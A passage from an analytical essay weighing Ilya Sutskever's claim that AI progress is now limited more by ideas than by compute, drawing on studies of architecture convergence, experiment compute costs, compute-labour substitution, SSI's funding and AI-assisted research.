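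Random choice is a weak baseline here, however, because test writers design wrong answers to be tempting, and students also tend to fall for the same ones. Errors in the answer key also make models appear to share mistakes, since two good models will both choose the correct answer and be marked wrong. The study shows that models' errors are far from independent, but not how much more alike they are than the errors of people with similar schooling.

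### What the similarity says about methods

Patel asked Sutskever why models from different companies are so similar. Sutskever attributed this to pre-training, because the models learn from the same data. He said differences begin to appear in RL and other later training, which each company designs for itself. His explanation is reasonable, and Jiang and colleagues also suggest shared data as a possible cause, along with models learning from text that other models wrote. Outsiders can't test the explanation properly because they don't know what each company trained on.

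If he is right, similar answers are poor evidence that the laboratories lacked ideas, because even a laboratory full of original thinkers would train on the same internet data as the others. Two companies can also reach the same answer by very different methods and keep the differences secret.

Open models offer a more direct view because anyone can read their code. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that alternate between attention, which draws on other parts of the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds that recent models are still structurally close to OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. Most of the changes save memory or computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, splits its feed-forward layers into many "experts" and uses only a few at a time, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's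 671 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has a very similar overall design but uses fewer, larger experts and a different form of attention.

Türkoğlu (2026) measured this in *The novelty exposed*, using a popular code library. Of the 48 language-model architectures added to the library in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often Meta's Llama. The attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional setting that is off by default.

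This doesn't show that scaling narrowed the field. From 2020 to 2023, when the effect should have appeared, only 7 of 43 new architectures borrowed that much. The share jumped in 2024, around the time the library's programmers began to write new models as edits of old ones, and Türkoğlu could not separate that habit from a real change in design. Small changes in code can also have large effects, and the count leaves out training data and RL, where much of the recent progress came from.

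A more flattering explanation for the similarity is that researchers may have kept the transformer because they tried alternatives and found them no better. Türkoğlu recounts that in 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the transformer in a single shared implementation and found that most did not improve performance. If researchers kept the transformer for that reason, the field had many ideas but few good ones, which is a different problem from the one Sutskever describes.

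### New methods and new companies

Reasoning models are the hardest development to reconcile with Sutskever's account. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, during what he calls the age of scaling, so a laboratory devoted to scaling still had room for a new method that changed the direction of the field. Sutskever told Patel that o1 was arguably not an especially compute-heavy project.

Later events fit Sutskever's account better. Other companies soon built reasoning models, and he described this as the usual pattern, in which one company makes an advance and the others scramble to produce something similar. Fast imitation would leave many companies sharing few distinct ideas at any given moment, even if new ideas kept arriving. It would also produce the convergence that he blames on the word "scaling", even if the word had no influence.

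Investors have meanwhile backed companies whose founders want to pursue alternatives to scaling, such as SSI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a long-standing critic of language models, has founded another, and Richard Sutton, who helped create reinforcement learning, co-founded a third, Oak Lab. Sutton also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that many advocates of scaling cite because it argues that methods that make use of growing compute outperform others in the long run.

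Sutton's plans differ greatly from the standard recipe. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed describe agents that keep learning from their own experience. They think agents must do this because the world is far too complex for any model to learn in advance. Networks that keep learning tend to lose old skills as they pick up new ones, a problem Sutton considers "totally curable". The long-term target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Their approach is close to Sutskever's picture of a learner that starts with little knowledge, so at least two companies are pursuing that idea.

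Some new AI companies still follow the scaling approach. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati co-founded, plans to deploy at least one gigawatt of NVIDIA's systems, partly to train frontier models. NVIDIA has also invested in the company.

These investments show that money was available for research with no guaranteed result, which Sutskever said companies find much harder to fund. But Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun were already among the most famous researchers in the field when they sought it. Their success is weak evidence that an unknown researcher with an equally unusual idea could have raised money in 2022, or persuaded a large laboratory to provide the chips to test it.

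## Whether ideas are now scarcer than compute

Sutskever thinks a researcher needs fairly few chips to test an unusual idea. He told Patel that research can run short of ideas or of the compute and engineering needed to carry them out. In the 1990s some people had pretty good ideas but only enough compute for very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. Compute has since grown so much that he finds it "far from obvious" that research needs the largest amount available. More compute still helps in building the best system, especially when competitors all use the same methods.

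Sutskever's claim is about the compute needed to test one idea. A laboratory may have enough compute to test any single idea but not all of its ideas, in which case compute limits its progress.

### AlexNet, the transformer and o1

Sutskever said AlexNet used two GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models, and as one of its creators he is a good witness. For the transformer he gave a range of 8 to 64 GPUs. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and trained their models on one machine with eight GPUs, so the low end of his range is right for the original paper. Their largest model took 3.5 days and about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. For a modern run of 10^26 operations, the ratio is

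10^26 / (2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 4.3 million

At the same speed, the 2017 machine would need more than 40,000 years to finish the modern run.

The ratio compares an experiment with a finished product, which makes the invention look as if it needed very little compute. The transformer only had to beat the translation systems of 2017. It scored two points higher than the best of them on the standard English-to-German test, with less than a third of the training compute. Someone with a new idea for language models in 2026 has to show that it would improve systems trained with millions of times more compute. Some abilities they might want to improve, such as reasoning through a long problem, may not appear at all in a model as small as the original transformer.

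Sutskever gave no figure to support his remark that o1 was not especially compute-heavy. Reasoning training also starts from a model already pre-trained at great expense. The experiment may have needed little additional compute at OpenAI, which owned such a model, but nobody could have run it in the 1990s or even in 2017. Researchers outside the large laboratories can now download capable models, which supports Sutskever's case, although they then depend on someone else's scaling.

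### A catalogue of innovations

These three examples are all famous successes. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at a less selective list of 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

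About half of the innovations would have been possible for researchers who had only as much compute as it took to train GPT-2, or only eight H100s, a common NVIDIA chip. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any training, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still required many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of spreading training across a large cluster, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Sutskever guessed that 64 GPUs from 2017 would equal about two of today's. Barnett's hardware figures suggest that this guess was cautious, because the 64 GPUs together would be roughly two-thirds as fast as a single H100.

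The compute requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that need substantial training, the operations used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing speed a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 operations in 2028, about three times what GPT-3 took. That is far beyond a university laboratory with eight GPUs, but 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025, and the largest runs have been growing faster than the experiments. On these figures, a well-funded company can test important ideas without having the most compute, as Sutskever says.

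The catalogue leaves out much of the compute used to find those ideas, though. Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, which rarely include the failures, and many of the papers did not test their innovation at large scale. If one idea in twenty works and each takes the same compute to test, finding a good one takes, on average, twenty times as much compute as the successful experiment. The catalogue also excludes RL and whatever the closed laboratories have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have designed smaller experiments and abandoned bad ones sooner, so the published totals may exceed what the innovations needed.

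How large laboratories use their own compute gives some idea of the missing cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A company that had run out of ideas would have little reason to use so much of its compute this way. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those experiments tested new ideas and how many adjusted old ones, and adjusting old ideas would be consistent with a shortage of new ones.

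### Recognising a good idea in a small experiment

Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous immediately. He said people adopted it after seeing it work with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. This validation took a lot of compute even in the early years. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a follow-up study, tuned the network for English-to-Czech translation. Its experiments took about four years of GPU time, roughly 50 times as much as Vaswani and colleagues needed to train their largest model.

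Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which would fail at a larger scale. Sutskever replied that a company doing something different does not need the maximum scale to prove it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how SSI would choose among the 50 ideas.

The choice is difficult because some ideas are worth much more at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure an idea's value by how many times it reduces the compute needed to match the old method. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers estimate that at 2023 scale, the original switch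 to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Most later changes to the transformer gave less than a twofold gain, and their value hardly changed with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency up to 2023. Two changes, the transformer and Hoffmann's rule for growing parameters and data together, account for 88% of it, measured in doublings. This supports Sutskever's view that a few fundamental ideas are worth more than many small refinements. It also supports Patel, since most of the benefit went to developers who had the compute to use those ideas at scale.

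In its first paper, the transformer beat the best translation system with less than a third of the compute, a result that would stand out among 50 candidates. SSI could also use the method of Gundlach and colleagues, who trained models of several small sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly their errors fell. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some ideas may perform worse at first and overtake later, which would make them harder to recognise.

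Extrapolating from small models can also go badly wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use too little data, partly because they had fitted their scaling law to models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who followed that advice at 2023 scale would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed Hoffmann's. Their own figure of 350 for the transformer is also uncertain, because it depends on extending curves far beyond the models they trained.

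Sutskever relies partly on judgement. He told Patel that when an experiment contradicts him, he keeps going because of a "top-down belief" about how AI should work, since the fault may be a bug. Such a belief could save a good idea that looks weak at small scale, but it could also keep a researcher working on a bad one for years. Only further experiments would show whether the idea was good.

### Whether researchers can substitute for compute

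Better judgement would matter most if skilled researchers could make up for a lack of compute by choosing their experiments well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far they can. They model research effort as

F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight given to compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If it is below 1, adding more of either soon stops helping unless the other also increases.

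Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight, and a laboratory then gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. Its research effort grows about 30-fold if σ = 2, but slightly less than doubles if σ = 0.5, however good the additional researchers are.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and the companies shifted their spending strongly towards it. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

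They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their economic model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

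The answer therefore depends on whether researchers have to test ideas at close to frontier scale, which Sutskever and Patel disagreed about. If small experiments are reliable enough, the first estimate applies and SSI can compete. Otherwise, the second applies and SSI is at a severe disadvantage.

The data are too weak to decide between them, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs in 2024. The definitions may differ, but a gap that large shows that outsiders know little about how companies divide their compute. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability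 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later economic model of AI research, acknowledges that compute for experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves it to future work.

### SSI's money

SSI had raised $3 billion when Sutskever spoke to Patel. Sutskever argued that its disadvantage against larger companies was smaller than it looked, because much of their compute goes to inference, they need many engineers and salespeople, and some of their research goes into product features. Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. That figure already excludes inference, so Sutskever's main point does not apply to it. His remaining argument was that large laboratories divide their compute among many more projects.

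If SSI spent the whole $3 billion on compute over three years, it would have $1 billion a year. If OpenAI divided its compute for experiments equally among more than five or six projects, each would get less than SSI could put into one. OpenAI may well do that, since it works on text, images, video and several products. But it can also move compute to whichever project starts to look promising, and SSI has no such reserve.

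SSI's smaller budget also gives Sutskever a motive to play down compute. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* observes that all three men's positions have shaped their views. Sutskever held his view before he founded SSI, and in 2023 he denied that hardware was limiting his work, though with access to OpenAI's computers he was unlikely to notice a shortage. Companies with large data centres have the opposite motive, and in December 2026 Anthropic's Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

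On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA announced an investment in SSI and a partnership that would increase SSI's compute tenfold. By then SSI had raised more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, and Globes put NVIDIA's contribution at about $5 billion. In the announcement, Sutskever called SSI's research "worthy of scaling up".

One could read this as a reversal, because eight months earlier Sutskever had told Patel that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct. If the small experiments had been that convincing, SSI might have published them before buying a much larger computer.

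The deal fits his thesis better if it is seen as the expected next step, since a company would scale up an idea after it passed smaller tests. NVIDIA said it made the agreement after getting rare access to SSI's research, so at least one outsider seems to have found the results convincing. But NVIDIA sells the chips, so it profits from another large customer whether or not the research is good. Other researchers cannot check the results until SSI releases a model or a paper.

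### If AI supplies the ideas

Sutskever's comparison would change completely if AI systems could produce many good research ideas. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found the company progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

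Patel thinks that AI research suits current models because it rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Before 2017, many researchers understood that attention could carry information across long texts and make training easier to run in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, the field had the ideas and compute it needed and lacked only a person to combine the ideas. A model that kept trying combinations could fill that role.

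The right combination is easier to see afterwards, however. In 2015 it would have been one of many plausible proposals, and somebody would have had to test them. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI laboratories care whether a method works and can make progress without new theory. This is a good answer for improvements to existing methods, but it is less convincing for Sutskever's problem of why people generalize better than models, where researchers may first have to work out what to test.

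If AI did make ideas plentiful, compute would become the scarcer resource. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, multiplying labour by a hundred less than doubled the research effort. AI researchers also use compute themselves. According to Patel, the heaviest AI users on OpenAI's research staff went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

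Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4, short of the required factor of four. They add that the effect has been growing, so it may still reach 15%.

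They also expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making inference faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Gundlach attributes most past gains to a new architecture. AI could therefore speed up much of a laboratory's work while compute continued to limit the search for an architecture as important as the transformer.

In the 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutskever what a laboratory would gain from running many copies of him. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from "people who think differently rather than the same". Current models would have the same problem if their research ideas are as alike as their answers to open-ended prompts. Sutskever suggested that competition might help, since an agent that can see what the others are trying has a reason to try something else. The agents would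 then produce a wider range of ideas, and the laboratory would need more experiments to choose among them.
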